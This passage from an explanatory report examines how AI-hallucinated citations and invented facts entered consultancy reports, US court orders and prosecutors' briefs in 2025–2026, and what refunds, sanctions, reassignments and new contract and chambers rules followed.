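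A correction is harder to accept when it cites a different source altogether. Within hours, the White House replaced five of the seven invented studies in the MAHA report with different ones. The new studies may support the report's claims, but the claims cannot have been based on them.

Correcting a citation's title or other details also does not help when the report misrepresents what the source says. According to the journalist's query, Deloitte had used Carney's article to justify design principles for the welfare system, while the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

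Deloitte Canada "firmly stands behind the recommendations" in the health plan, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. That defence fails if an invented source supplied part of the analysis. A conclusion about cost-effectiveness drawn from a made-up paper has no support until somebody finds real figures. The recommendation might still be sensible for other reasons, but the province paid for evidence to support it.

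Replacing invented sources with real ones also fails when the law requires evidence. Congress reserved three quarters of the teen pregnancy funding for copying programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the health department required body literacy in those programs too. Its own notice acknowledged a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", so the department could hardly swap in real evaluations of the approach.

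Cooper had objections besides the false references. According to Public Citizen, which represents the plaintiffs, he held that the policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious" because the department had imposed this and other criteria without explaining them. He might well have blocked it even if all seven articles had been real. Crosscheck overstates the ruling by saying he found that the policy was built on citations that do not exist.

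Davis's 3% is a poor measure of the damage, because it ignores how the references were used. Suppose each recommendation depends on five references and the false ones are spread at random. The chance that a recommendation depends on at least one false reference is then

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{15}{450}\right)^5 \approx 16\%$$

At South Africa's 10%, it is 41%. CBC had also found *at least* 15 false sources, so 3% was a minimum.

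To settle whether false references affect a report's findings, an outsider should delete each one and check what else supports the sentence it was attached to. In Australia, Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed what the firm called an "independent review", and the firm then declared its findings unaffected.

### Refunds, discipline and questions

Australia's employment department could demand money back from Deloitte because the last payment depended on the report meeting professional quality standards. Deloitte had also broken its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. It still kept almost four fifths of the fee, and the department continued to rely on the work.

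Losing future government work would hurt a consultant far more. In December 2025 officials told senators that the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a later Senate hearing, describes how suspension affected another firm, McNair yellowSquares, in an unrelated case. McNair was suspended from its supplier panel for a year. Its managing director resigned, and the firm introduced spot checks and GPS tracking to verify its data.

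The same briefing lists Deloitte contracts worth more than A$7 million each with the defence and education departments, both active in late 2025. It reports no breaches of the supplier code of conduct on consultancy contracts of A$2 million or more, a threshold that excluded the contract for the jobseeker report. Australian contracts require suppliers to notify the government of "significant events", such as matters that could harm its reputation. Deloitte told the finance department that it did not consider the errors serious enough to have a material adverse impact.

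A civil servant has no fee to refund but can face discipline if the employer knows who was responsible. In Newfoundland, the co-chairs blamed the government, and the minister said he did not know how the errors had occurred. A record of who had edited the reference list would have helped to trace them. Malatsi promised "consequence management", a South African term for holding officials to account, according to Bulletin's *Minister Malatsi withdraws AI policy over fake references scandal*. In Alaska, the head of the department had used the AI.

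Ministers answer to parliament and the press. Their questions can bring out facts, as they did in the Australian Senate, but a bad answer carries no automatic penalty. Davis denied any use of AI, and only another government admitted it. The White House declined to answer.

Courts can intervene when a document has legal effects. The grant conditions cost organisations money, so those organisations could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires US agencies to explain their decisions. The MAHA report imposed no conditions on anyone, so a critic would have found it much harder to get a judge to examine its footnotes.

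None of these documents was signed by anyone with duties like those of a lawyer filing a brief. Deloitte could even limit in advance who might rely on its work. In *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the statement accompanying the Australian report, Deloitte accepts "no duty of care" to anyone but the government. A jobseeker who lost benefits because of an error in the report would therefore struggle to hold the firm liable.

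Newfoundland's professional regulator for accountants opened an investigation of the health plan after a resident complained, according to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*. The regulator later said it would not investigate Deloitte, FIPA reports.

### What the new contracts require

The Australian government published model contract clauses on AI in March 2025, before Deloitte delivered its report, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025). But the department had hired Deloitte three months before the clauses were published, and the law firm Mallesons points out that they were optional.

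An undated email from the Department of Finance describes updated templates for hiring consultants. Departments now choose whether to allow AI. If they do, the consultant must explain beforehand which systems it will use, how and to what extent. The contract also requires the consultant to use only systems "approved by the entity", to carry out "quality assurance checks on AI System outputs" and to keep "detailed records" of the systems' use.

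Under those terms, Deloitte's unapproved formatting step would have breached the contract even if it had produced no errors. The duty to keep records would have made it easier to establish what happened. The duty to check adds less, since Deloitte's staff had already been trained to compare AI output with the sources.

Newfoundland changed its contract templates on December 2, 2025, ten days after the story about the health plan, and updated its bidding forms in January. The new wording, quoted in *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (Brake, 2026), requires bidders to "fully declare all intended or potential uses/applications of AI towards satisfying the ..." and to restrict or disable AI functions if the province asks. The procurement minister, Barry Petten, said the government may now refuse a supplier's use of AI or audit it. Canada's federal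 procurement department also requires suppliers to identify AI use in advance, according to paNOW.

A declaration made before the work starts is useful for planned uses of AI, but it is less likely to catch last-minute use, such as tidying footnotes with a chatbot. The Newfoundland wording that Brake quotes covers privacy, security and operational risks, but does not require suppliers to check that their sources exist. It also applies only to suppliers. If the co-chairs are right about where the Education Accord's false references came from, the new clauses would not have prevented them.

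## 2025–2026: court orders containing invented law and facts

A court order binds people until the judge or a higher court changes it, so an invented case in an order can do more direct harm than one in a brief or a government report. The retired judge in *Lacey v. State Farm* noticed fabricated authorities before he relied on them, but several American trial judges relied on such authorities in their orders.

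### When the winning lawyer writes the order

In many American courts, the lawyer who wins a motion drafts the order, and the judge signs it with or without changes. This saves judges time, but an error in the winner's brief can pass straight into the ruling.

*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia Court of Appeals opinion, describes what looks like an example. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce from Nimat Shahid in April 2022, after they had separated. He notified her by publication (a printed notice instead of papers delivered to her), which the law allows only after a diligent search. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023, Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist.

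The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have written the order, since she had cited the same two cases in her response to Shahid's request. Shahid pointed this out on appeal. Lynch ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were either fictitious or irrelevant. She cited one of the invented cases to support a demand that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees. The appeals court ordered Lynch to pay $2,500, the most its rules allow.

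The appeals judges made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order, because their court corrects legal errors and cannot take evidence. They suspected AI, partly because 73% of the citations in Lynch's brief were bad and researchers had found that general-purpose models hallucinated at least 75% of the time on questions about a court's core ruling. The invented cases themselves are better evidence than that comparison, which is weak because the 75% measures how often old models misdescribed a ruling, not how often they invented one.

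Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing. That would normally have defeated her appeal, because appeals courts presume that a trial judge followed the law unless the record shows otherwise. Watkins held that the two nonexistent cases were enough to rebut this presumption. The appeals court vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing, without deciding whether the husband had searched properly.

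Watkins also repeated a warning from *Mata* that fake opinions might tempt a litigant to defy a ruling by pretending to doubt that it is genuine, though a person in Shahid's position could have real doubts.

### An intern and a law clerk

On June 30, 2025, the day of the Georgia decision, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers wrote to the court on July 22 about errors in the opinion, which Grassley (2025) later listed in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them, and gave the wrong outcomes for cited cases. Neals withdrew it on July 23.

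Neals wrote in his explanation that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without authorisation. His office already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had told staff of the ban only verbally. He has since put it in writing. He called the release of the opinion "human error" and said that its quick withdrawal had avoided irreparable harm. The opinion was withdrawn soon after the lawyers complained, but it had stood for three weeks by then.

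Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi withdrew an order on the same day as Neals, in an unrelated case, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. Teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations had sued over House Bill 1193, a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On July 20 Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term block that lasts until a court can hold a fuller hearing.

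Most of this order's errors were factual. It listed as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been in the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). They included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). These are plausible opponents of such a law, as one would expect from a model generating likely plaintiffs. The order also listed two defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles and cited declarations, or sworn written statements, from four people who appear nowhere in the record. It attributed to House Bill 1193 four phrases that are not in it, such as "institutional bias". It also stated, without evidence, that three universities or colleges had already cancelled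 DEI programmes because of the law.

Unlike most invented facts, the false parties and witnesses were easy to check, because a court's docket lists the parties and everything they have filed. Anyone who compared the order with the docket for a few minutes would have found the 11 extra plaintiffs.

Wingate (2025) said in October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to summarise public information on the docket, and had entered nothing confidential. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several reviews, including a citation check, but this early draft had not been through them and "should have never been docketed". Wingate did not say who had posted it or whether he had read it first. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and said he had dealt with the clerk's conduct.

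This explains the first order but not the corrected version, which replaced it on July 23 and still relied on a fabricated 1974 appeal ruling, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. According to News From The States, Mississippi Today reported that month that it could not find the case. Either the usual review missed the nonexistent case, or Wingate's chambers had skipped the review twice in four days.

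An Oklahoma judge has also admitted issuing fictitious citations generated by AI, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026).

### Thirteen weeks without an explanation

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on July 22. Wingate took the order off the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date. The state then asked him to restore the first version as a superseded order. It expected an appeal and argued that the parties were entitled to a "complete and accurate record", according to another News From The States report.

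He refused on August 1. According to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he said the correction did not affect the substance of the ruling and so fell within Federal Rule 60(a), which lets a judge correct "clerical mistakes" and slips arising from oversight. He added that neither party had asked him to cancel or modify the order.

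The rule suits a wrong date or a miscopied sum but is a poor fit for declarations by people who may not exist. Plaintiffs seeking a restraining order must show, usually through declarations, that they will probably suffer serious harm without it. The claim about three cancelled programmes also concerned harm. Some of the stated grounds for the order had therefore been invented, even if Wingate would have reached the same result without them. In October he wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

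Wingate's better argument for removing the first order was that people, especially those without lawyers, might cite it in later cases. But he could have left it on the docket with a warning like Castel's watermark on "Varghese". He told the clerk's office to keep a copy but would not restore the order to the docket.

For weeks, outsiders could only guess at the cause. Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami who studies AI in the legal system, was reluctant to blame AI at first and could not understand how basic facts from the case record had gone wrong. Judges Castel and Manasco got answers from lawyers more quickly because each ordered the lawyers to explain themselves by a set date. A party to a case cannot order a judge to do the same.

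The explanation came in response to a letter that Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent to both judges on October 6, 2025. Grassley (2025) described the errors in the Mississippi order and the sequence of corrections. He asked whether the judges, their clerks or other staff had used generative AI, and whether anyone had entered confidential case information into it. He also urged both judges to restore their original orders to the docket, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

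Wingate answered on October 21, thirteen weeks after the state reported the errors. The lawyers in *Mata* took ten weeks to admit where the cases they cited came from. Unlike them, Wingate had not lied in the meantime, but he had declined to explain the errors. Grassley published both judges' letters on October 23. The evidence that AI caused these errors is stronger than in most court cases because both judges admitted it in writing, but it rests on their own accounts of what happened in their chambers.

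### The Fifth Circuit takes the case away

In August 2025, after a hearing, Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law until a final ruling. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit. On August 21, 2026, the appeals court told both sides to be ready to argue whether another judge should take over because of the AI errors (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

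At the argument ten days later, Judge Jerry Smith asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether the errors were "a pretty serious matter". McDuff agreed but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order. One of the judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

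The injunction itself gave McDuff some support for this. In his *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Wingate recorded that the plaintiffs' witnesses, among them a doctoral student and a law professor, had testified in court, while the state had called none. The injunction therefore had supporting evidence that no chatbot had produced. The corrected restraining order, however, came within three days and reached the same result as the first, with the false parties and witnesses removed. A reader of the two orders cannot tell whether those details had never mattered to the decision or nobody had reconsidered it without them.

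On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and told the chief judge of Wingate's district to assign the case to another judge. Smith, writing for himself and one colleague, called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and Wingate's orders "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". Robinson and Arrington both set out the grounds. The majority pointed to the parties who were never in the case, the phrases missing from the statute, and the declarants, who in Smith's words "do not appear in the record at all and may not even exist". It also found that the corrected order still cited *Cousins*, fifteen months after Mississippi Today had questioned it, and held that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent.

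Smith's footnote about the missing order may be the most useful part for other courts. Wingate had removed the first restraining order from public view, and the judges were "grateful" and "lucky" that the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Otherwise, the appeals court might have had only the cleaned-up version to read.

Smith also accused the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of manipulating the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". Wingate had admitted the use of AI only in the July order, so Smith's suggestion that AI was involved in the injunction is a guess. An accidental hallucination is also not evidence of a political motive. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the opinion's last paragraph, which vacated the injunction, sent the case back and ordered the reassignment.

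The Fifth Circuit calls reassignment an extraordinary power and has two tests for using it, neither specific to AI. Under the first, the court weighs whether the judge would struggle to put aside views already expressed, whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice, and how much work the change would duplicate. Under the second, it asks whether an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. The majority found that Wingate's conduct met both tests. The ABA Journal's *5th Circuit keeps count* reports that the same court took six cases away from Lynn Hughes, a Texas judge who had repeatedly refused to let parties gather evidence.

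The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate and did not decide whether the law is constitutional, though it gave the next judge ten pages of instructions on how to approach that question. In the meantime, Mississippi can enforce the law again, and a school that breaks it twice can lose state funding. The plaintiffs lost the injunction although they had no part in drafting the July order. That loss cannot be attributed entirely to AI, because the majority's objections to Wingate's reading of precedent might have been enough on their own to overturn the injunction.

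### What a court or a legislature can do

The federal system separates the correction of an order from the punishment of the judge who issued it:

| Remedy | Who decides | Effect on the order | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction or withdrawal | The same judge | The judge replaces or cancels it | None |
| Appeal | A higher court | The court upholds, changes or vacates it | None, apart from criticism |
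| Reassignment | Usually a higher court | None by itself | Loses the case |
| Misconduct complaint | Senior judges of the region | None | Anything from a private rebuke to a pause in new cases |
| Impeachment | Congress | None | Removal from office |

A party harmed by a false order can use the first three, but normally cannot sue the judge for damages because of judicial immunity. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied this immunity to an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. The judge held no hearing, and the girl had no lawyer. Her family told her she was having her appendix out. She sued years later and lost. The Court held that judges are immune for their judicial acts even when they act wrongly, maliciously or beyond their authority, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. That immunity would therefore also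 cover a judge who issued a restraining order drafted with Perplexity. Courts generally extend it to law clerks who help a judge decide a case.

Immunity does not prevent discipline. Anyone may file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but the chief judge of the region may dismiss one that is "directly related to the merits of a decision". Whether that covers a hallucinated citation is open to argument. Citing *Cousins* could be treated as a legal mistake to be corrected on appeal, or as a failure of the diligence that the judges' code of conduct requires. The second reading seems better, because the citation did not come from legal reasoning, and disciplining a judge for not looking up a case would not require anyone to decide whether the ruling was right.

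Even a successful complaint has limited effect. Under the Constitution, federal judges appointed for life keep their posts "during good Behaviour", and Congress may not reduce their pay. Their colleagues can censure them, stop giving them new cases for a time or ask them to retire, but cannot dismiss them. Only Congress can remove them, by a majority vote in the House of Representatives and a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate has removed eight judges. In 1805 it acquitted Justice Samuel Chase, whose opponents objected to how he ran trials, and politicians have since generally taken the acquittal to mean that Congress should not remove judges over their rulings.

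Judges have all this protection because they often rule against people who would like to punish them. Wingate had already ruled against Mississippi twice when the state asked for another judge. If judges could lose their post or salary over a fabricated citation, officials could search the orders of unfriendly judges for errors and ignore the same errors in favourable orders.

Other countries have a permanent body that questions judges. In November 2023, Brazil's National Justice Council, which supervises judges' conduct, demanded an explanation from a federal judge whose ruling contained false precedents from ChatGPT. The judge blamed an assistant's mistake and the courts' heavy workload. American judges gave similar excuses, but they were responding to a politician who had taken an interest rather than to a body responsible for questioning them.

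### A double standard?

Vance and Bose write that more lawyers now face punishment for hallucinations, "but there's little accountability when the roles are reversed." The Enterprise-Tocsin, a Mississippi newspaper, reports that critics have made the same complaint. Grassley argued that federal judges "should be held to a higher standard" than lawyers because their rulings are binding.

By contrast, courts imposed penalties in two other Mississippi cases. In May 2025, a federal judge in the north of the state dismissed the federal claims of a woman suing a school district without a lawyer, "partially as a sanction" for fabricated authorities. The ruling is listed by Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI. In *Withers*, all four lawyers were removed from the case. The Fifth Circuit itself had sanctioned Heather Hersh eight months before it took the DEI case away from Wingate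 without penalizing him.

The woman's case differs from those of Wingate and Neals because her judge thought she had chosen to "manufacture precedent out of whole cloth" when she could not find any. Nobody has accused Wingate or Neals of deliberately inventing anything. But lawyers also face penalties for carelessness alone. Wingate said a junior had used AI and the work went out unchecked, which is close to the explanation Manasco rejected from the supervising lawyer in *Johnson v. Dunn*. He also mentioned his "very busy docket", an excuse judges seldom accept from lawyers.

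One argument for treating judges differently from lawyers is that a litigant who loses because of a judge's mistake can appeal, and an appeals court will read the order closely. Lawyers' filings get no such routine check, so courts need penalties to keep lawyers honest. This argument is persuasive in the Georgia case, where the appeal restored Shahid's chance of a hearing. It is weaker for rulings that a party cannot appeal until the case is over, such as most refusals to dismiss a claim, because the parties may settle before then based on an order nobody verified.

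They can also say that judges do face consequences. Wingate has been a federal judge for 41 years, and an appeals court has now called his work a botch job in an opinion reported nationwide. Judges with life appointments have little to lose besides their reputation. But publicity is an uneven penalty, since it fell hardest on the judge whose case was politically contested, while the Oklahoma judge drew far less attention.

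The strongest objection, judicial independence, applies to punishing judges but not to requiring them to explain their errors. Wingate could have given his October explanation in July without any threat to his independence. A rule could require judges to keep a withdrawn order on the docket, mark it as withdrawn and briefly state what went wrong. It would not let anybody punish them for a ruling, and it would have given the Fifth Circuit its record without relying on luck. Wingate noted that no policy required him to mark a corrected opinion as substantively altered, which is an argument for adopting one.

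### Rules for judges' chambers

Chief Justice John Roberts had warned federal judges about AI in his annual report for 2023, writing that its use requires "caution and humility" and describing lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which supports the federal courts, sent Grassley an account of the courts' work on AI along with the two judges' letters. A task force had drawn up interim guidance in 2025 that permits the use of AI but advises against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. Under the guidance, judges and staff should verify AI output independently and are accountable for work done with it. The guidance also encourages each court to set its own policy.

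Most of this restates what a careful judge would do anyway, and individual chambers decide the details. Neals chose a written ban, which is easier to enforce than a spoken one. But his intern had already broken the spoken rule, and a ban works only if someone can detect a breach. A citation check catches a fabricated authority whether or not the intern admits to using ChatGPT.

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff to print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Staff cannot print a nonexistent case such as *Cousins*, so the printing rule should stop fabricated authorities. It would also help with false quotations if someone reads the printouts. It does less about invented plaintiffs and witnesses, whom the second clerk would have to check against the docket. By Wingate's own account, the July draft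 skipped every existing review, so another review will help only if staff cannot post an order without it.

Many judges' staff probably face the same risks, because AI is now common in chambers. In a Northwestern University survey of federal judges released in March 2026, more than 60% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only about 22% used one daily or weekly, the Queens Daily Eagle reports. The question seems to cover much more than chatbots that draft orders. A judge might reasonably count citation-checking software, for example, since Wingate mentions that his contains AI.

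The figures describe judges who replied, who may differ from those who did not. If a share r of the judges contacted responded and 60% of them used AI, the share s among all those contacted lies somewhere in the range

$$0.6\,r \;\leq\; s \;\leq\; 0.6\,r + (1-r)$$

The lower end of the range is the share of judges using AI if none of those who didn't respond use it, and the upper end is the share if all of them do. With a response rate of one in four, for example, the range would run from 15% to 90%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end. Judges who dislike AI may have ignored the survey, which would make it overstate use, while judges who use AI quietly may have preferred not to say so, which would make it understate use.

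New York's state courts have gone further than the federal guidance by controlling which AI tools their employees can use. Staff may use only tools the courts have vetted, only on court devices, and only after a training course. These rules protect confidentiality well and make it harder for staff to claim they didn't know about hallucinations. They are less certain to prevent hallucinations, because tools that publishers built for lawyers have also invented material, and an employee can still open ChatGPT on a personal phone. In January 2026 the court system also warned of security and bias risks in a 154-page report on how AI could widen public access to the courts.

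In November 2026 Michelle Hinchey, a New York state senator, introduced a bill that would make fabricated legal authority in a judge's order a form of misconduct. Judges could still use AI. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which can already admonish or remove state judges, would investigate how much the judge was to blame and whether the false material affected the outcome, then decide on any sanction. Hinchey says the bill would be the first such law in the country and plans to push for it in the 2027 session.

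The bill deals sensibly with the objection about judicial independence. A commission can check whether a cited case exists, so it could find misconduct without second-guessing the judge's view of the law. The bill would also apply to a judge who never used a chatbot but signed a lawyer's draft without checking it, as the Georgia judge apparently did. This would give judges a reason to read the winning side's drafts before signing them.

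The main weakness of New York's new law is its definition of fabricated legal authority, which, according to the Queens Daily Eagle, means statutes or case law that do not exist. That definition clearly covers only *Cousins* among the errors in Wingate's two orders. The false plaintiffs and the four absent witnesses are invented facts, and the CorMedix opinion's errors, as Grassley listed them, were false quotations and misreported outcomes. A New York judge who issued an opinion like the CorMedix one might not fall under the law.

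## 2025–2026: prosecutors and government lawyers

In September 2025 a Georgia trial judge denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who is serving life in prison plus 13 years for murdering and falsely imprisoning Kenneth Herring. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, had written most of the judge's order. Nine of the cases it cited did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. Ten weeks earlier, another Georgia court had vacated the order in *Shahid v. Esaam* for much the same reason.

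FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026) reproduces the decision of the state's Supreme Court. At the hearing of Payne's appeal, the justices asked Leslie whether the citations had been in her draft, and she said she did not believe so. After the court demanded a written explanation, she admitted using AI for the draft order and her briefs without verifying the citations. She also listed twelve more cases in her trial-court briefs that did not support her arguments, and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief.

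On May 5, 2026, the court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and admonished her office. It also vacated the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had drafted. Payne remains convicted, and the judge may again deny her a new trial.

### Why a prosecutor's citation is different

An invented case usually puts money at risk in a private dispute, but it can help keep somebody in jail when a prosecutor cites it. Prosecutors concede that the stakes are higher, according to Daily Journal's *AI errors by prosecutors reach California Supreme Court in sanctions fight* (2026).

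Prosecutors also have a duty that private lawyers do not. In *Berger v. United States* (1935), the US Supreme Court wrote that the government's interest in a criminal case is "not that it shall win a case, but that justice shall be done." Prosecutors must therefore hand over evidence that helps the defendant. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor who discovers a false citation in an old brief should tell the person it was used against, even if nobody asks.

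Defendants often lack the means to check prosecutors' citations. In Nevada County, California, the public defender's office handles most criminal cases on less than half the district attorney's budget. A lawyer for one defendant there told the California Supreme Court that neither the office nor the trial judges have the resources to check every citation, according to Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*. If that is typical, courts will catch a smaller share of false citations in criminal cases than in civil ones, where the opponent may be a large firm.

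### Six briefs in Nevada County

Between August and November 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed six briefs with false citations in four criminal cases. Santina, White and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*. They represent one of the defendants, Kyle Kjoller, and present his side, but they draw heavily on the prosecutors' own filings.

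Amelia Vogt, a deputy district attorney, wrote the first brief, which opposed Kalen Turner's attempt to exclude evidence under the constitutional limits on searches. The brief attributed quotations to four cases, but those quotations do not appear in any case. The judge noticed, and on August 28 warned Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command, about AI hallucinations.

Madison Maxwell, who was in her first job after law school, wrote the other five. In two of them she opposed requests by Taylor McGrath and Alvin Mosley for mental health diversion, which pauses a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. The McGrath brief cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions, and only one was both real and accurately cited throughout.

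Maxwell's brief against Kjoller reached the appeal court on September 4, a week after the judge warned Stuart. Kjoller, a welder charged with illegal gun possession, had filed a habeas corpus petition, which asks a court to decide whether a detention is lawful. In arguing to keep him in jail, Maxwell cited three nonexistent cases. The volume and page numbers she gave led to real rulings on whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon, an arbitration clause, and uninsured motorists. She had declared under penalty of perjury that the brief's contents were true.

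Kjoller's lawyers, from the public defender's office and the nonprofit Civil Rights Corps, exposed these errors and then found the false citations in the other cases. The prosecutors did not identify any of the errors before someone else did.

Maxwell filed her last two briefs on November 13, three days after the office adopted an AI policy. They were supposed to correct the McGrath and Mosley filings. In one place she deleted an invented quotation but still cited the case for a point it does not discuss, which is harder to spot than a false quotation. The office did not finish correcting the briefs until January 2026.

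### The office's explanations

After Kjoller's lawyers asked for sanctions, Stuart phoned Thomas Angell, the acting public defender. By Angell's account, she first told him that the invented cases were real lower-court decisions, then that they were real civil cases Maxwell had cited by mistake. She also suggested that it was unethical to raise the possibility of AI without a good basis. Stuart later described her side of these exchanges as "inquisitive".

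Maxwell denied using AI. She told Kjoller's lawyers that she had confused cases open in different browser tabs, and told the judge in McGrath's case that she had put quotation marks around words she meant to italicise. Jesse Wilson, the elected district attorney, whose name is on all six briefs, admitted in November 2025 that a prosecutor had used AI in Turner's case but denied it in Kjoller's and McGrath's. In a public statement, the Nevada County District Attorney's Office said the errors in two other filings were "promptly corrected", though the corrected McGrath and Mosley briefs still contained errors.

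In February 2026 the office conceded that it had committed sanctionable misconduct and that the citations bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations. Maxwell went further in a sworn declaration that August, which Johnson (2026) describes in the CalMatters article *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*. She said she had used AI to edit court documents without knowing that it could insert nonexistent cases. She could not say which errors came from AI, which from her own drafting and which from "brain fog" caused by diabetes.

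Maxwell also accused Stuart of urging prosecutors to use AI without a policy or training, and of refusing to let her report the errors and apologise at once. Stuart had earlier told the appeal court that "immediately" after the Turner hearing, the office warned its prosecutors not to rely on AI. If both accounts are true, the prosecutor who most needed that warning either did not receive it in time or did not understand it.

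### The appeal court changes course

The appeal court at first denied the request for sanctions without an inquiry. In January 2026, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, California's Supreme Court sent the matter back and required the appeal court to order the office to explain why it should not face sanctions. The office replied that it had dealt with the problem internally and that the court did not need to do anything more.

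The office's record weakens that argument. It warned its staff in August and adopted a policy in November, but filed false citations after each. It also told the court that an audit of 18 months of briefs had found only "minor or non-substantive citation issues", but by March it had not told the defence which cases were affected. Stuart had earlier dismissed the errors in the McGrath brief as "citation inaccuracies". Maxwell had told a judge that she copied one false citation from another brief, which the office had still not identified. Copying from old briefs can spread an invented case through an office even if no one uses a chatbot again.

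In August 2026, the appeal court announced plans to appoint a referee to take evidence and make factual findings, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*. Johnson describes this as appointing a judge to consider whether to sanction the district attorney. No findings had been reported by early December, so the claims about what Wilson and Stuart knew remain allegations.

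### The Justice Department

On July 15, 2026, Hala Jarbou, the chief federal judge in western Michigan, rebuked the US government over a citation in an immigration case. An immigration judge had granted Izzeddin Daghra release on a $35,000 bond, but the government put the bond on hold while it appealed. In May it filed a brief arguing that Jarbou's court had no authority to intervene, and cited an appeals court ruling, *Taylor v. Hott*. No such case exists, and the page cited contains a ruling on commercial arbitration.

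Jarbou wrote that generative AI had "likely" produced the citation, but imposed no sanction for the time being. She dismissed the case because the 90-day hold had run out and Daghra could post the bond. Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026) attributes the filing to Blanche, then the acting attorney general, because the docket lists the government's filings as submitted "by Todd Blanche". That is weak evidence that he wrote it, since detainees commonly name the attorney general as an opposing party and dockets list filings under the party's name. The author has not been publicly identified.

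Derence Fivehouse, a retired Air Force colonel representing himself, sued the Defense Department in North Carolina after his health insurance stopped covering a class of drugs used for diabetes and weight loss. Rudy Renfer, an assistant US attorney, wrote a brief in response that contained false quotations and misdescribed rulings. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1434*, Renfer said he had used AI after losing an earlier draft.

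Renfer's first written explanation did not mention AI. At a hearing in March 2026 he admitted using it and called this "the worst decision I've ever made in my 30-year career", according to Harrison (2026) in *Prosecutor Resigns, Judge Shows Slide Deck On AI Errors*. Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers repeatedly said that Renfer's explanations "strained credulity", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error*. Renfer told the court he was leaving, but Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* quotes his office confirming that it had terminated him.

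Numbers publicly reprimanded Renfer in April, finding that he had intentionally submitted false material. Numbers imposed no fine because Renfer had already lost his job and was under investigation, according to *More Than a Fine*, an article by the law firm Klemchuk.

On November 17 the Justice Department's internal ethics office disclosed that it had referred two lawyers for possible discipline over their use of AI. ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026) reports that the misconduct included misleading a judge about how AI errors got into a filing and putting confidential documents into a public AI tool. Aronberg (2026), in *Trump’s DOJ Exposes Its Own Lawyers in Embarrassing AI Scandal*, attributes these to two different lawyers. The breach of confidentiality did not involve a hallucination. The ethics office named neither lawyer, but the conduct in court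 resembles that of Renfer, whose office had referred his case to the same investigators.

### Who can punish a prosecutor

| Case | Who wrote the filing | Head of the office | What happened to the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Turner* (California) | Amelia Vogt | Jesse Wilson | Inquiry pending |
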